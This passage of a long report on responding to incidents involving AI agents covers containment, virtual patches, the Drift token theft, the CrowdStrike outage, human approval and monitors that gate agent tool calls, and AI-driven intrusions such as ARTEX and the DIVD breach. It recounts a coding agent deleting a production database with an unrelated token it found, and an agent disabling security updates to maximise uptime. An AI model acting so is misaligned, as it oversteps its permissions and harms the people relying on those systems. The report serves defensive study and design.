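| Stop every copy | All actions by that agent anywhere | The whole service | Each copy's context and unfinished work | Restart a few copies of a checked version, then the rest |

The best choice is the mildest step that closes the route the attacker is using, and a responder can go straight to it. Pausing a session does not stop a thief who has copied the agent's token to another machine, so that case calls for revoking the token immediately. Making memory read-only prevents the agent from saving new false instructions, but the agent can still read old ones. CoSAI's playbook for poisoned memory therefore has responders first suspend access to the suspect part of the memory, and later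 delete or relabel the records.

Some of these steps may not work as responders expect. Many agents run on a model hosted by another company, so cutting all outbound connections also cuts the agent off from its model. Some services don't check whether an access token has been revoked, so a revoked token may keep working until it expires. Teams need to discover these problems in drills.

Saving evidence first can make the response too slow, because copying a large memory or disk may take longer than the theft. Mild steps, such as pausing a session or withdrawing a tool, destroy very little evidence, so software can take them immediately, copy the evidence, and then move on to steps that might erase some of it. Logs already stored outside the agent's reach shorten the delay further.

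Starting with mild steps also reduces the harm from false alarms. The defender that Nyberg and colleagues trained could act only on whole machines, and its false alarms might have done less damage if it could have suspended a single session. It also partly addresses the complaint that containment leaves customers waiting, since the heating shop's agent could keep answering questions about valves while its email tool was off.

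After containing an agent, responders still have to find out what it has already done. Kovrr points out that an agent working in a loop can carry out thousands of operations in the hours before anyone notices. To trace them, responders have to match records from every system the agent could reach, which usually takes far longer than revoking a token.

### Virtual patches

When the flaw is in the software around the model, responders can often block it with a virtual patch. Suppose an agent looks up invoices through a connector that pastes the invoice number straight into a database query. An attacker gets the agent to look up invoice "1042 OR 1=1". Because 1=1 is always true, the query matches every record and the database returns all the invoices.

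The team first reproduces the attack on an isolated copy of the system and works out which part of it the attacker cannot do without. In this case, every version of the attack needs something other than a number in the invoice field. A rule that accepts only digits there is therefore better than one that blocks the text "OR 1=1", which the attacker could change to "OR 2=2".

Next, the team replays the original attack, tries variants and runs the rule against past requests. This last test might show that the company's credit note numbers begin with C, so the rule has to allow that letter too. The team then installs the rule at a gateway that every request to the connector passes through. At first the rule may just log what it would have blocked, then start blocking once the log looks right. Meanwhile, a developer corrects the connector so that the database can no longer treat an invoice number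 as a command.

The rule works because invoice numbers have a fixed form. A filter on wording gives weaker protection against prompt injection, because an attacker can keep rewording the instructions hidden in a web page. A virtual patch also protects only the traffic that passes through it. If another program can reach the connector without using the gateway, anyone who controls that program can still exploit the flaw.

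Cato Networks, a company whose customers send their network traffic through its cloud service, says it has automated the whole process. Cato says its service had already cut the usual cycle from weeks to hours, and it now claims a world record of 45 minutes to protect customers against a newly discovered vulnerability, according to Computer Weekly's *AI agents help Cato slash ‘time-to-protect’ from new CVEs* (2026). Its AI agents monitor disclosures, select the important ones and reproduce the exploit in an isolated environment. They then write a signature, which is a pattern that identifies the attack, test it for false positives and disruption, and deploy it across Cato's service. Cato says this runs under human supervision but without human involvement.

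The 45-minute figure is Cato's own claim, based on experimental conditions. Computer Weekly does not name the vulnerability, give the number of trials or cite an independent test. Cato also claims "near-zero false positives" without giving a rate. Even if the 45-minute figure is right, it measures how quickly Cato can block a disclosed flaw, and customers still have to patch their own software. But it makes sense to automate blocking first, because removing a bad filter is usually easier than reversing a bad change to the software.

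### The Drift token theft

In August 2025, several companies had to cut off an AI chatbot's access to hundreds of customers' systems before anyone knew how the attacker had got in. The chatbot, Drift, belongs to the sales-software company Salesloft. Businesses put it on their websites to turn conversations with visitors into sales leads, which it files in the customer database Salesforce. To file them, Drift held OAuth tokens, credentials that let one service use an account on another without a password. An access token usually works for a limited time, and the service uses a refresh token to get new ones.

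According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an attacker had access to the company's GitHub account between March and June 2025, then entered Drift's cloud environment and took customers' tokens. These tokens meant the attacker didn't need to trick the chatbot's model. Google analysts Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the attacker used the tokens to export Salesforce data from 8 August to at least 18 August. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

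The companies' own statements give the following sequence.

| Date in 2025 | Who acted | What they cut off | What the attacker had already obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 August | Salesloft, working with Salesforce | All active access and refresh tokens for Drift's connection to Salesforce | Salesforce data from many customers, taken since 8 August |
| 25 August | Cloudflare, one of the customers | Its Drift user account, with the client ID and secrets | The text of its support cases, taken by 17 August |
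| 28 August (announced) | Google | Tokens for the Drift Email application, and Drift's link to Google Workspace | Email from a very small number of accounts, accessed on 9 August |
| 28 August | Salesforce | Drift's connections to Salesforce, Slack and the marketing product Pardot | The data listed above |
| 5 September | Salesloft | The whole Drift service, which it took offline | Tokens for Drift customers' connections to other services |

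Salesloft also replaced the client keys that it managed centrally, which invalidated all the affected OAuth tokens. Customers who had connected Drift to other services with API keys had to revoke each key themselves at the service concerned, because Salesloft could not do it for them.

The internet-infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025) published the most detailed account by a victim. The attacker first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account on 12 August, spent several days exploring it and taking some case data, and exported the text of its support cases on 17 August in just over three minutes. That was too fast to rely on a person to stop the export once it had begun. But the first login came more than four days earlier, which left ample time to revoke a token if anyone had acted on that login. Salesloft revoked the tokens three days after the export, and Cloudflare learned that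 it was a victim only on 23 August.

Revocation did not end the danger, because the stolen data contained more credentials. Larsen and colleagues judged that the attacker mainly wanted these, and saw the attacker searching for passwords and Amazon cloud keys. Cloudflare searched its stolen support cases and found 104 of its API tokens. It replaced them all and saw no suspicious activity involving them. Larsen separately warned customers that the attacker might have taken sensitive data before the revocation, and told them to find and replace any exposed credentials.

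The first containment step was also too narrow. On 20 August, Salesloft disclosed a security issue but did not say that anyone had stolen tokens (Krebs on Security, 2025). It told customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce that they were unaffected. Eight days later, Google found that the attacker had also used Drift Email tokens, and advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised. The stolen tokens also included ones for Slack, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI, according to Krebs on Security.

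Salesloft's notice also asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce. Anyone who did so that day reversed the containment step before the cause was known, and gave new tokens to a system that nobody had yet confirmed was secure. Salesloft saw no evidence of continuing malicious activity at the time, but the incident-response firm Mandiant later dated the intrusion from 22 March to 5 September.

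Containment also disrupted customers' work. As a precaution, Salesforce disconnected Salesloft's main sales product too, although Salesloft reported no evidence of malicious activity there. Sales staff could no longer import Salesforce records or send updates between the two systems, and their forecasts were out of date or unavailable. When the connection returned, Salesloft had to help customers reconcile their data before synchronisation could resume. Drift was offline until 16 September, and some of its connections took longer to return.

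Even so, waiting for a full diagnosis would have been worse. Mandiant finished its investigation and remediation on 30 September, 41 days after the first mass revocation. If the stolen tokens had stayed valid until then, the attacker would have had almost six more weeks to use them.

### Limits to set before an incident

The same attack failed against Okta, an identity-management company that also used Drift. According to Okta's *The Salesloft incident*, someone tried to use a stolen Drift token to enter the company's Salesforce account, but the account accepted connections only from approved network addresses. Okta had set this limit beforehand, so the protection did not depend on an alert or a quick response. CyberScoop reports that many companies do without such limits because setting them up is slow manual work that needs help from every vendor involved. Okta says in *First Drift, now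 Gainsight* that it also escaped a similar token theft that began in late October 2025 at the software firm Gainsight.

How precisely a team can contain an agent also depends first on whether each agent has its own identity. If an agent borrows an employee's account, its actions are logged as the employee's, and revoking the account locks out both. If ten agents share one account, a responder has to stop all ten. Kovrr recommends recording the machine's identity separately and having agents digitally sign the work they hand to each other, because the agent that takes the harmful action may be several handoffs away from the one that started it. O'Brien also wants every agent action tied to a named person. An owner can do both by giving each agent its own identity and recording who is responsible for it.

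Short-lived credentials limit the damage from a theft that nobody has noticed. Larsen and colleagues advise companies to set session timeouts for connections to Salesforce, and after the attack Cloudflare began replacing the secrets for its outside services every week. But an attacker who needs three minutes can finish before a one-hour token expires. An attacker who also holds the refresh token can keep obtaining new access tokens, so revoking only the access token may achieve very little.

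Default-deny permissions block everything that the owner has not explicitly allowed. O'Brien recommends them for the programs a system may run, and recommends giving every agent and token the least possible privilege. In Cloudflare's case, the stolen credential allowed its holder to export the text of all the company's support cases, which a chatbot for website visitors probably never needed to do. With a narrower permission, the thief could have taken much less. O'Brien also recommends inspecting data before it leaves a device, which can catch misuse of access that an agent does need.

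Segmentation divides a network into zones and controls what can pass between them. Mandiant confirmed that Drift and Salesloft's main product were separate, and found only limited reconnaissance by the attacker in the main product's environment. But Salesforce had cut off both products during the investigation. Segmentation reduces disruption most when a company can immediately show its partners that the zones are separate.

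None of these limits can undo a completed action, so Kovrr advises owners to sort an agent's tools in advance by whether their effects are reversible. An owner can usually restore a changed database record and may be able to recall a payment within a certain period, but cannot unsend an email. Tools with irreversible effects need a barrier before the action, such as a person's approval or the 60-second hold in the heating-shop example.

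### Temporary measures that become permanent

Critics of containing first object that leaving the flaw in place gives the attacker time to find a way around the control. They also doubt that the repair will follow. If the control causes no trouble, nobody hurries to replace it, and after a year its purpose may be forgotten. If it causes a lot of trouble, the owner may remove it before the repair is ready. In both cases, the urgency of the repair depends on how inconvenient the control is, when it should depend on how dangerous the flaw is.

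Goldman accepts that mitigation is temporary and does not replace the patch. His second clock is meant to keep the unfinished repair visible, and he wants organisations to name an owner for the period before the patch. He gives no figures on how often the patch follows. Prompt repair is also far from certain when there is no workaround. Cato cites figures from the telecoms company Verizon showing that organisations fully mitigated only just over half of the vulnerabilities in edge devices (equipment such as firewalls at the border of a network) in 2025.

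An expiry date on the temporary control would help, as with the time-limited workarounds in the guide by Nelson and colleagues. The date should trigger a review and an alarm if the repair is late, rather than switch the control off and reopen the flaw. Until the repair arrives, the team also needs to retest the control periodically, because a control that blocked last month's exploit may not block a new variant.

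Some temporary measures should stay. If an agent did not need a permission before an attack, it does not need it afterwards, and narrower permissions may be the best lasting fix available for prompt injection. Drift came back with privileges cut to the minimum, and Salesloft kept shorter sessions for its internal systems. The critics have a stronger case with ordinary software flaws, such as the one in the invoice connector, because a developer can remove that flaw completely, while the filter protects only the requests that pass through it.

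## The case for human approval of consequential changes

Removing a flaw completely means changing a working system, and a bad change can do more damage than the attack it was meant to stop. An attacker who takes over one mail agent can misuse whatever that agent can reach, but a faulty update to the mail software harms every agent that installs it. An automated pipeline can install the update everywhere within minutes, and because it comes from a trusted source, it doesn't have to get past the company's defences as an attacker does.

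Supporters of human approval would still let software contain an incident immediately, but they want a named person to agree before it makes a change that is hard to reverse or affects many systems. They can point to two costly failures, neither of which involved an attacker.

### CrowdStrike's faulty update

The security company CrowdStrike makes the Falcon sensor, which runs on customers' computers and looks for signs of attack. On Windows, part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike released new sensor code in stages, first to its own computers, then to early adopters, then to everyone. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind.

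CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes a second, faster way to update the sensor. Files called Rapid Response Content add new patterns of behaviour for the sensor to look for, without changing its code. An automatic validator checked these files, but CrowdStrike did not release them in stages.

The fault dates from February 2024, when the sensor gained the ability to detect attacks that misuse named pipes, a Windows feature that lets programs exchange data. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the definition of this detection ability listed 21 inputs, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. The tests missed the mismatch because they accepted any value for the 21st input, so the sensor never had to read it. The first four sets of patterns, released in March and April, also accepted any value for that input and worked normally.

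On 19 July, a new file of patterns required a specific value for the 21st input. The validator assumed there were 21 inputs, so it passed the file. Sensors that received the file tried to read a value past the end of the list, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that it crashed more than eight million devices in those 78 minutes, which is about 100,000 a minute. Withdrawing the file protected machines that had not yet received it, but did not restore the ones that had crashed. Ten days later, about 99% of the usual number of Windows sensors were online.

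There was no emergency that day. The file was part of regular operations and was meant to collect data on possible new attack techniques, so a few hours' delay would probably have done customers very little harm.

The CrowdStrike failure is better evidence for staged release than for human approval. An approver would have seen that the file had passed validation and that four earlier releases had succeeded, and CrowdStrike gives both among its reasons for deploying it. A trial on a few dozen machines would very likely have exposed the fault. CrowdStrike now releases each new set of patterns to a test group, then to successively larger groups of machines, and lets customers choose when and where to install it.

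### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, the AI coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database that PocketOS's customers were using. It did so with a single request that took nine seconds. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* while he was still trying to recover the data.

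The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it found mismatched credentials. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to manage web domains, but it could also be used to delete production data. Railway's programming interface did not require confirmation. The volume's backups were stored with it, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old.

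The next morning, people came to collect rental cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping them reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered all the data. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab, who works at Railway, says that the company also keeps off-site backups for disasters and that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable.

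Crane says Railway did not let customers limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but admits that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. He also says Railway's web dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours so customers could undo them, while its API deleted data immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API.

The deletion matters for automated response because the agent was attempting a repair. A response agent would do the same kind of job with wider permissions, and would often encounter credentials that don't work because responders have just revoked them.

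Cursor's standing rules told the agent not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them, but they did not prevent the deletion. When Crane asked what had happened, the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment. A model's explanation of its own behaviour may be wrong, but the excessive permissions and missing confirmation were dangerous whatever the reason. Crane argues that the hosting service has to enforce such limits itself, and wants destructive operations to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete, such as a text message to a person. Human approval would probably have prevented the deletion, since anyone asked whether to delete the production database during a test would have said no.

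### What governments recommend

On 1 May 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced guidance on agentic AI that it had written with the US National Security Agency, ASD and three other agencies. The guidance recommends classifying an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. It also recommends that a person give approval before an agent takes a high-impact action, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records.

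The agencies want a system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval. Otherwise an agent could classify a deletion as routine and go ahead without approval. For moderate-stakes actions, the agencies suggest approval by several agents, and for high-stakes actions they also want a person's approval.

One of the agencies' hypothetical scenarios involves an agent that installs security patches and can write to almost any file. A malicious insider asks it to install a patch on every machine and "clean up the firewall logs." The agent does both, which destroys evidence. The agencies therefore recommend holding every request to delete logs or audit records until a person has reviewed it.

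The guidance also supports fast responses. It recommends automatically restricting an agent's permissions when the agent behaves unexpectedly, and using monitoring data to produce patches quickly. But it advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, that would rule out an agent that repairs production systems, even if a person approved each change.

*Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026), from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), gives AI a larger role, with software running several response playbooks at once while people oversee high-impact decisions. It would let software act alone only when the action is narrow, approved in advance and reversible. Restoring a system or rolling back data would need human approval because either can destroy recent work. In July, after OpenAI models under test had broken into the AI platform Hugging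 Face, ASD again recommended approval points for higher-risk activities and said that agents could greatly strengthen cyber defence. All of this is expert advice, and the agencies do not cite trials comparing responses with and without human approval.

### Who may authorise what

An organisation has to turn this advice into specific permissions before an incident. The table shows one way to do that, based on how easily responders can reverse an action and how many systems it affects. "Automatic with notice" means the software acts first and immediately tells a person who can reverse the action.

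| Action | Can responders reverse it? | Systems affected | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause one agent's session | Yes, by resuming it | One session | Automatic |
| Hold a suspicious outgoing email | Yes, by releasing it | One message | Automatic |
| Make one agent's memory read-only | Yes, by changing a setting | One agent | Automatic |
| Revoke one agent's tokens | Yes, by issuing new ones | One agent and its connections | Automatic with notice |
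| Withdraw the email tool from every copy of an agent | Yes, though customers wait | All copies | Automatic with notice |
| Try a tested guardrail rule on 5% of copies | Yes, by removing it | A few copies | Automatic with notice |
| Extend that rule to every copy | Yes, but it may already have blocked legitimate work | All copies | One approver |
| Install a tested software patch on one service | Usually, by reinstalling the old version | One service | One approver |
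| Restore one database from a checkpoint | Only partly, because newer data may be lost | One database and its users | One approver |
| Update kernel-level software on every machine | Not remotely, if the machines crash | The whole company or all customers | Two approvers, after a staged trial |
| Permanently delete a production volume or its backups | No | Every service that uses the data | Two approvers |
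| Delete audit logs | No | Every investigation that needs them | Two approvers |

Two approvers offer more protection than one only if they decide separately and neither made the request. They also need to approve through a channel the agent cannot use. An agent that can read an approver's email could find a confirmation code there and approve its own request.

In the heating-shop example, human approval would have added little delay. The table allows the pipeline to suspend the session and withdraw the email tool without approval. A person could have reviewed the guardrail rule during the 14 minutes between its trial on a few agents and its release to the rest. The delay would have been longer at three in the morning with nobody on duty, but the email tool would have stayed off until someone answered, so customers would have waited and the attacker would still have been unable to send the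 records.

The level of approval an action needs can change when the system changes. For example, Railway's 48-hour delay on deleting a volume makes the request reversible during that time, so one approver may be enough. Each time an organisation gets better at undoing mistakes, it can automate more without accepting more risk.

### Making automated changes safer

A staged rollout limits how many systems a faulty change can reach. The pipeline installs the change on a small first group and compares that group's crashes, blocked tasks, response times and number of alerts with those of the rest. If the first group does worse by more than a set amount, the pipeline stops the release and restores the old version. Otherwise, it waits for a fixed period before moving to a larger group. The halt has to be automatic because a fault can spread faster than anyone can investigate it. The pipeline also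 has to treat missing reports as possible failures, since a crashed machine cannot send them.

A larger first group is more likely to reveal rare faults. Suppose a bad rule breaks one agent in every 1,000. A trial on 50 agents has only about a 5% chance of including an affected one, while a trial on 3,000 has about a 95% chance. Other faults appear only at month-end or under heavy load, so a short trial can miss them however many agents it includes. Agents outside the first group lack the fix during the trial, so containment needs to stay in place.

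A checkpoint is a saved copy of a system's state. Before a destructive repair, such as deleting poisoned records or rebuilding a database, the pipeline should create a checkpoint and confirm that it can restore the system from that copy. The copy has to be recent and stored where the repair cannot damage it. PocketOS's usable backup was not recent, and its volume backups appeared to have been stored where they could be damaged.

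Teams also need to practise rollback before they depend on it. Restoring old software can fail if the new version has already changed the data format, and restoring old data discards whatever customers have entered since. CrowdStrike added rollback tests to its plans after the outage.

Some repairs fail without causing an obvious crash. Abdelwahab observes that after making a mistake, an agent tends to keep going and can make things worse while trying to fix it. A safer repair system measures the state of the service, makes one change and measures again. If the service is worse, the system reverses that change before trying anything else, so that failed repairs do not pile up. Suppose a repair agent changes a network setting and the share of failed requests rises from 4% to 30%. The system restores the old setting and checks that the share has returned to about 4% before trying another repair.

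This works only if the measurements include the replay of the original attack. If the system measured only successful requests, it might treat reopening a vulnerable connector as an improvement because more requests would go through. ASD and its partners give a similar example, in which an agent told to maximise uptime disables security updates to avoid restarts.

### Enforcing approval in software

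*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) shows how software can enforce an approval requirement whatever the agent plans to do. The paper's system, AgenticRV, intercepts selected tool calls and holds each one while separate programs called monitors check it. AgenticRV then releases or blocks the call.

In his demonstration, an incident-response agent can collect diagnostics, create a checkpoint, carry out a destructive repair and send a report. One monitor applies this rule to repairs:

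remediate ⇒ (approval within the last 6 steps ∧ checkpoint within the last 3 steps)

The agent may carry out the repair only if both conditions hold. Approvals expire because one given before several other actions may no longer fit the state of the system. The agent cannot satisfy the rule by claiming that someone approved the repair, because the monitor accepts only a record from a trusted approval function. The same monitor also blocks reports that the application has classified as containing secrets. A second monitor checks each report's text and destination.

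Ferrando tested the monitors on seven scripted sequences containing 34 tool calls, six of them unsafe.

| Active monitors | Unsafe calls carried out (of 6) | Safe calls blocked (of 28) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0 |
| First monitor only | 2 | 0 |
| Report monitor only | 2 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

The first monitor missed a report to an unapproved address and a secret that the application had wrongly classified as harmless. The report monitor missed a repair without approval and another whose approval had expired. A rejected request did not lock the agent permanently, so the agent could obtain what the request lacked and try again.

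An approval also has to apply to the right incident. In a second test, an agent with approval to send a report about incident A tried to send one about incident B. The system blocked the report when it recorded which incident each approval was for, but released it when Ferrando removed that information.

These tests show that the checks work as designed, but they don't show that the checks would make a real response safe. Ferrando wrote the sequences himself and chose the limits of six and three steps as illustrations. He also ran the system four times with a small language model, Llama 3.2, choosing the actions. The system blocked a repair without approval, a repair with an expired approval and a report containing a secret, and the safe run finished normally. Four runs are too few to estimate how often it would fail. In a separate timing test, one very simple monitor added about 0.3 milliseconds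 to a protected tool call, so nearly all the delay in an approval process would come from the person.

Ferrando also proves that the system prevents unsafe actions if every action passes through such a checkpoint, the monitor sees the true order of completed actions, and a missing or failed check blocks the action. The first condition can easily fail, as PocketOS shows. Railway's dashboard had a 48-hour undo period, but the agent used a different route without one.

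### When approval becomes a formality

Critics reply that people who receive too many requests stop reading them. An approver who gets 240 requests in an eight-hour shift has two minutes for each, without breaks. After a long run of harmless requests, the easiest response is to approve everything. Human approval then delays changes without protecting the organisation, which can blame the approver when something goes wrong.

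The Australian Signals Directorate lists oversight fatigue and overreliance on AI among the risks of using AI for defence. It tells buyers to ask vendors how they prevent automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's recommendation without checking it. It does not estimate how often tired approvers accept bad changes.

Sending approvers fewer requests would help most. If the authority table required approval for only 5% of those 240 actions, the approver would have 12 decisions to make and an average of 40 minutes for each. Organisations can also approve a whole class of action in advance, so that people still make the decision but have time to think about it. A team might spend a day deciding when software may revoke a mail agent's tokens, then let it do so during an attack without further approval.

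The remaining requests need to contain enough information for a real decision. A request that reads only "Apply recommended fix?" is easy to approve without thinking. A better one includes the exact change, the evidence for it, the number of systems affected, the test results and the way to undo it. Teams can check whether approvers are paying attention by occasionally inserting a harmless test request they should reject. If most approvers accept it, the approval step is not working.

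Using a second AI agent as the approver would avoid fatigue, and the joint guidance allows this for moderate-stakes actions. But if both agents run on the same model and read the same misleading log, they may make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate judgements.

An organisation may eventually want to stop requiring approval for actions that nearly always go well, but it needs a long enough record to justify that. If reviewers find no harmful change among 200 similar ones, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 1.5% at the 95% confidence level. CrowdStrike had only four successful releases of its named-pipe patterns before the one that failed in July. By the same calculation, four successes are consistent with a failure rate of up to 53%. That calculation also assumes that the next release resembles the earlier ones, but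 the July file differed from them because it was the first to use the 21st input.

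## How much time defenders have

Tests, approvals and staged rollouts take time, and how much time an organisation has for them depends on how fast its attackers move. People often confuse two intervals. The time to exploit runs from the public disclosure of a vulnerability to the first attack that uses it, and it determines how quickly a team must patch the flaw or block access to it. The time to harm runs from the attacker's entry to the damage, and it determines how quickly a team must contain a compromise. A company that patches too late may still remove the intruder before losing anything important.

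### From disclosure to exploit

Publishing a patch also helps attackers, because comparing the old code with the new shows where the flaw was. The 51-minute Drupal attack by Goldman's team at Miggo was a demonstration, but real attackers moved faster in October 2026, after a vulnerability called PHP2Shell was disclosed. O'Brien, the Symantec analyst, said in Dublin that the first reported attempts to exploit it came 19 minutes after disclosure. Infosecurity Magazine adds that Amazon detected an attempt four days before disclosure, when customers could not have known there was anything to patch. Both figures are for attempts, which may have failed, and neither shows how many vulnerable systems attackers reached that week.

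Defenders are far slower. The median of 43 days to finish patching, which Ramsey and Chakravarty cite, is about 1,200 times as long as Miggo's 51 minutes. This comparison exaggerates the problem because it sets one of the fastest known exploits against a typical patch, but it shows that patching somewhat faster will not stop the fastest attacks. A company that cut its patching time from 43 days to four would still be exposed when the first attacks began. But it would be exposed for 91% less time, and would be protected against everyone who tried the flaw in the following weeks.

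Official advice has moved towards much shorter deadlines. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), wants organisations to identify and address vulnerabilities within hours, not days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026). A company that now takes 43 days could probably do this only if "address" includes temporary measures such as a virtual patch. Haigh also recommends taking services off the internet if they don't need to be there, which protects them from outsiders whether or not a patch exists.

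### The Zero Day Clock's forecast

The Zero Day Clock is a public dashboard that tracks the time from a vulnerability's disclosure to confirmed exploitation. Its estimated average fell from one week in 2025 to one day in 2026, and its forecast for 2027 is one minute. O'Brien relied on this forecast in his Dublin talk.

The Clock's measure covers only vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited. Most published flaws are never exploited, so an average of one day does not mean that a typical new flaw is attacked within a day. Exploitation in recent years also tends to look faster than it was, because some slow cases have not happened yet. For example, an average calculated in December 2026 would leave out a flaw published that November but first exploited in the summer of 2027. Unless the calculation corrects for these missing cases, they will account for some of the apparent fall.

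The time to exploit also depends heavily on what counts as the first exploitation. For PHP2Shell, it was minus four days if Amazon's detection counts, but 19 minutes if only attempts after disclosure count. It may have been longer if only confirmed break-ins count. Choices like these may explain why Ramsey and Chakravarty cite an average of seven days before the patch, while the Clock puts exploitation a day after disclosure.

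The forecast of one minute for 2027 goes well beyond the two figures before it, which fall by a factor of seven, from a week to a day. Another fall of that size would bring the average to about three and a half hours, and reaching one minute at that pace would take almost four years. An average of one minute would also require almost no slow cases. If attackers took a day to exploit one vulnerability in 1,000 and exploited the rest instantly, the average would already be 1.4 minutes. A median could fall to one minute, as could an average that included many attacks from before disclosure, but one minute is not a credible prediction of the usual warning time on this evidence. The evidence for the direction of change is much stronger, and a company that needs days to patch is already too slow when the average is one day.

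### How fast an attack can do harm

ARTEX is a hacking tool made for testing security with the owner's permission. The user types a goal in ordinary language, and a series of AI agents scouts the network, looks for flaws and leaked passwords, breaks in and collects data. ARTEX has no language model of its own, so users connect one they choose. The developer published it in July 2026 and closed the source code on 8 October. By then people had copied it more than 12,000 times, according to YAC News' *AI tool ARTEX hacked GitLab in 35 minutes, Dutch NCSC says* (2026).

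The Dutch NCSC tested ARTEX on two isolated virtual machines, connecting it to a version of the Chinese model GLM 5.3 without safety restrictions. ARTEX took over a server running a two-month-old release of GitLab, a program for storing source code, in about 35 minutes and for about €2. It broke into a training website with deliberate flaws and defaced it in about one minute, for less than €0.20. The 35 minutes exclude the time spent identifying the GitLab version, which ARTEX had trouble doing. The agency describes its set-up as simple, with one release of the tool, one model and two targets.

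Attacks on real networks have taken longer. *Hacken zonder vakkennis*, an article on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen, reports that the FBI knows of victims whose attackers went from first reconnaissance to administrator rights in under three hours. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a ten-hour intrusion in which a person left the tactical work to AI agents.

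The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested AI models on a much harder target, a simulated company network with strong protections and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the network's research systems in every completed run. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

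| Target | Attacker | Interval measured | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training website with deliberate flaws | ARTEX | Start of attack to defaced site | About 1 minute |
| Outdated GitLab server | ARTEX | Version known to takeover | About 35 minutes |
| Some of the FBI's known victims | People using ARTEX | First reconnaissance to administrator rights | Under 3 hours |
| Network in the Unit 42 case | AI agents directed by a person | Whole operation | 10 hours |
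| Hardened simulated network | GPT-6.2 Astra | Start to administrative control | 15.4 hours (median) |
| The same simulated network | GPT-6 Astra | Start to administrative control | 42.6 hours (median) |

The rows are not directly comparable, but they differ enough to matter. Better protection can give defenders hours instead of minutes, although better models shorten that time. GPT-6.2 Astra took about a third as long as GPT-6 Astra.

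AISI's times could be too short or too long. AISI disabled the models' safeguards, and a routing error let them reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. But AISI says that better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve the models' results. The network's machines had automatic protection, but no human or AI was monitoring the network. Haigh says the test provides no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. Fifteen hours gives a team plenty of time to respond if it notices the attack in the first hour, but not if it waits until the next day to check its alerts.

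Patching cannot prevent many of these attacks. The UK's NCSC says that autonomous tools have been getting in through weaknesses that organisations accumulated over years, such as weak passwords on systems open to the internet. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* says the NCSC found that the attackers were using neither new flaws nor known flaws left unpatched. *AI agenten bij Vlaamse gemeenten en het DIVD* (Lahousse, 2026) likewise describes the attackers as faster and cheaper, not smarter, but includes known flaws among their usual ways in. A weak password has no disclosure date and no patch, so the time to exploit does not apply to it. The outcome then depends on how soon someone notices the intruder and what the intruder can reach.

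### The attack on the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure

The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD) is a largely volunteer group that finds security flaws and warns the owners of affected systems. At 19:27 UTC on 21 September 2026, a Monday evening in the Netherlands, an attacker broke in through its helpdesk software, Zammad. Two flaws unknown to Zammad's developers let the attacker run code remotely and gain full control of the server within seconds, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent used Zammad zero-days to breach Dutch vulnerability disclosure non-profit*. From there the attacker reached other services and copied data.

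DIVD concluded that an AI agent had carried out the attack, because it chose each new step immediately after the last and wrote long comments justifying what it did. The agent interfered with its own attempt to intercept traffic by trying lists of passwords at the same time, and DIVD called the attack "loud and very very messy." Merlon Security, which investigated, thought the tool was probably ARTEX, because the intruder had created an account with "artex" in its name and left files numbered the way ARTEX numbers its jobs.

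The noise triggered an alert in DIVD's monitoring at 19:43, according to YAC News, which drew on Merlon's forensic report. A volunteer first looked at the alert at 03:04 the next morning, and the team contained the attacker at 23:24 that evening. By these times, the whole attack lasted 27 hours and 57 minutes, although YAC News puts it at about 26 hours.

Symantec read DIVD's own assessment differently, counting 19 minutes to detection, another 19 hours before the response began, and nine more hours to containment. The total of 28 hours and 19 minutes is close to Merlon's, so the disagreement is mostly about when the response began. Both accounts could be right if the volunteer opened the alert at 03:04 but the team didn't begin to act until about 14:45, nearly 12 hours later.

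Press accounts also disagree about the date. Infosecurity Magazine says DIVD noticed suspicious activity on 24 September, but by Merlon's times the attack had ended two days earlier. The first post about the attack on the website of DIVD CSIRT, the institute's incident-response team, is also dated 24 September, so the magazine probably mistook the announcement for the discovery.

The effect of each delay is clearer if we count the actions the attacking agent could take during it. Suppose the agent made ten tool calls a minute throughout.

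| Interval | Symantec's reading | Calls | Merlon's times | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
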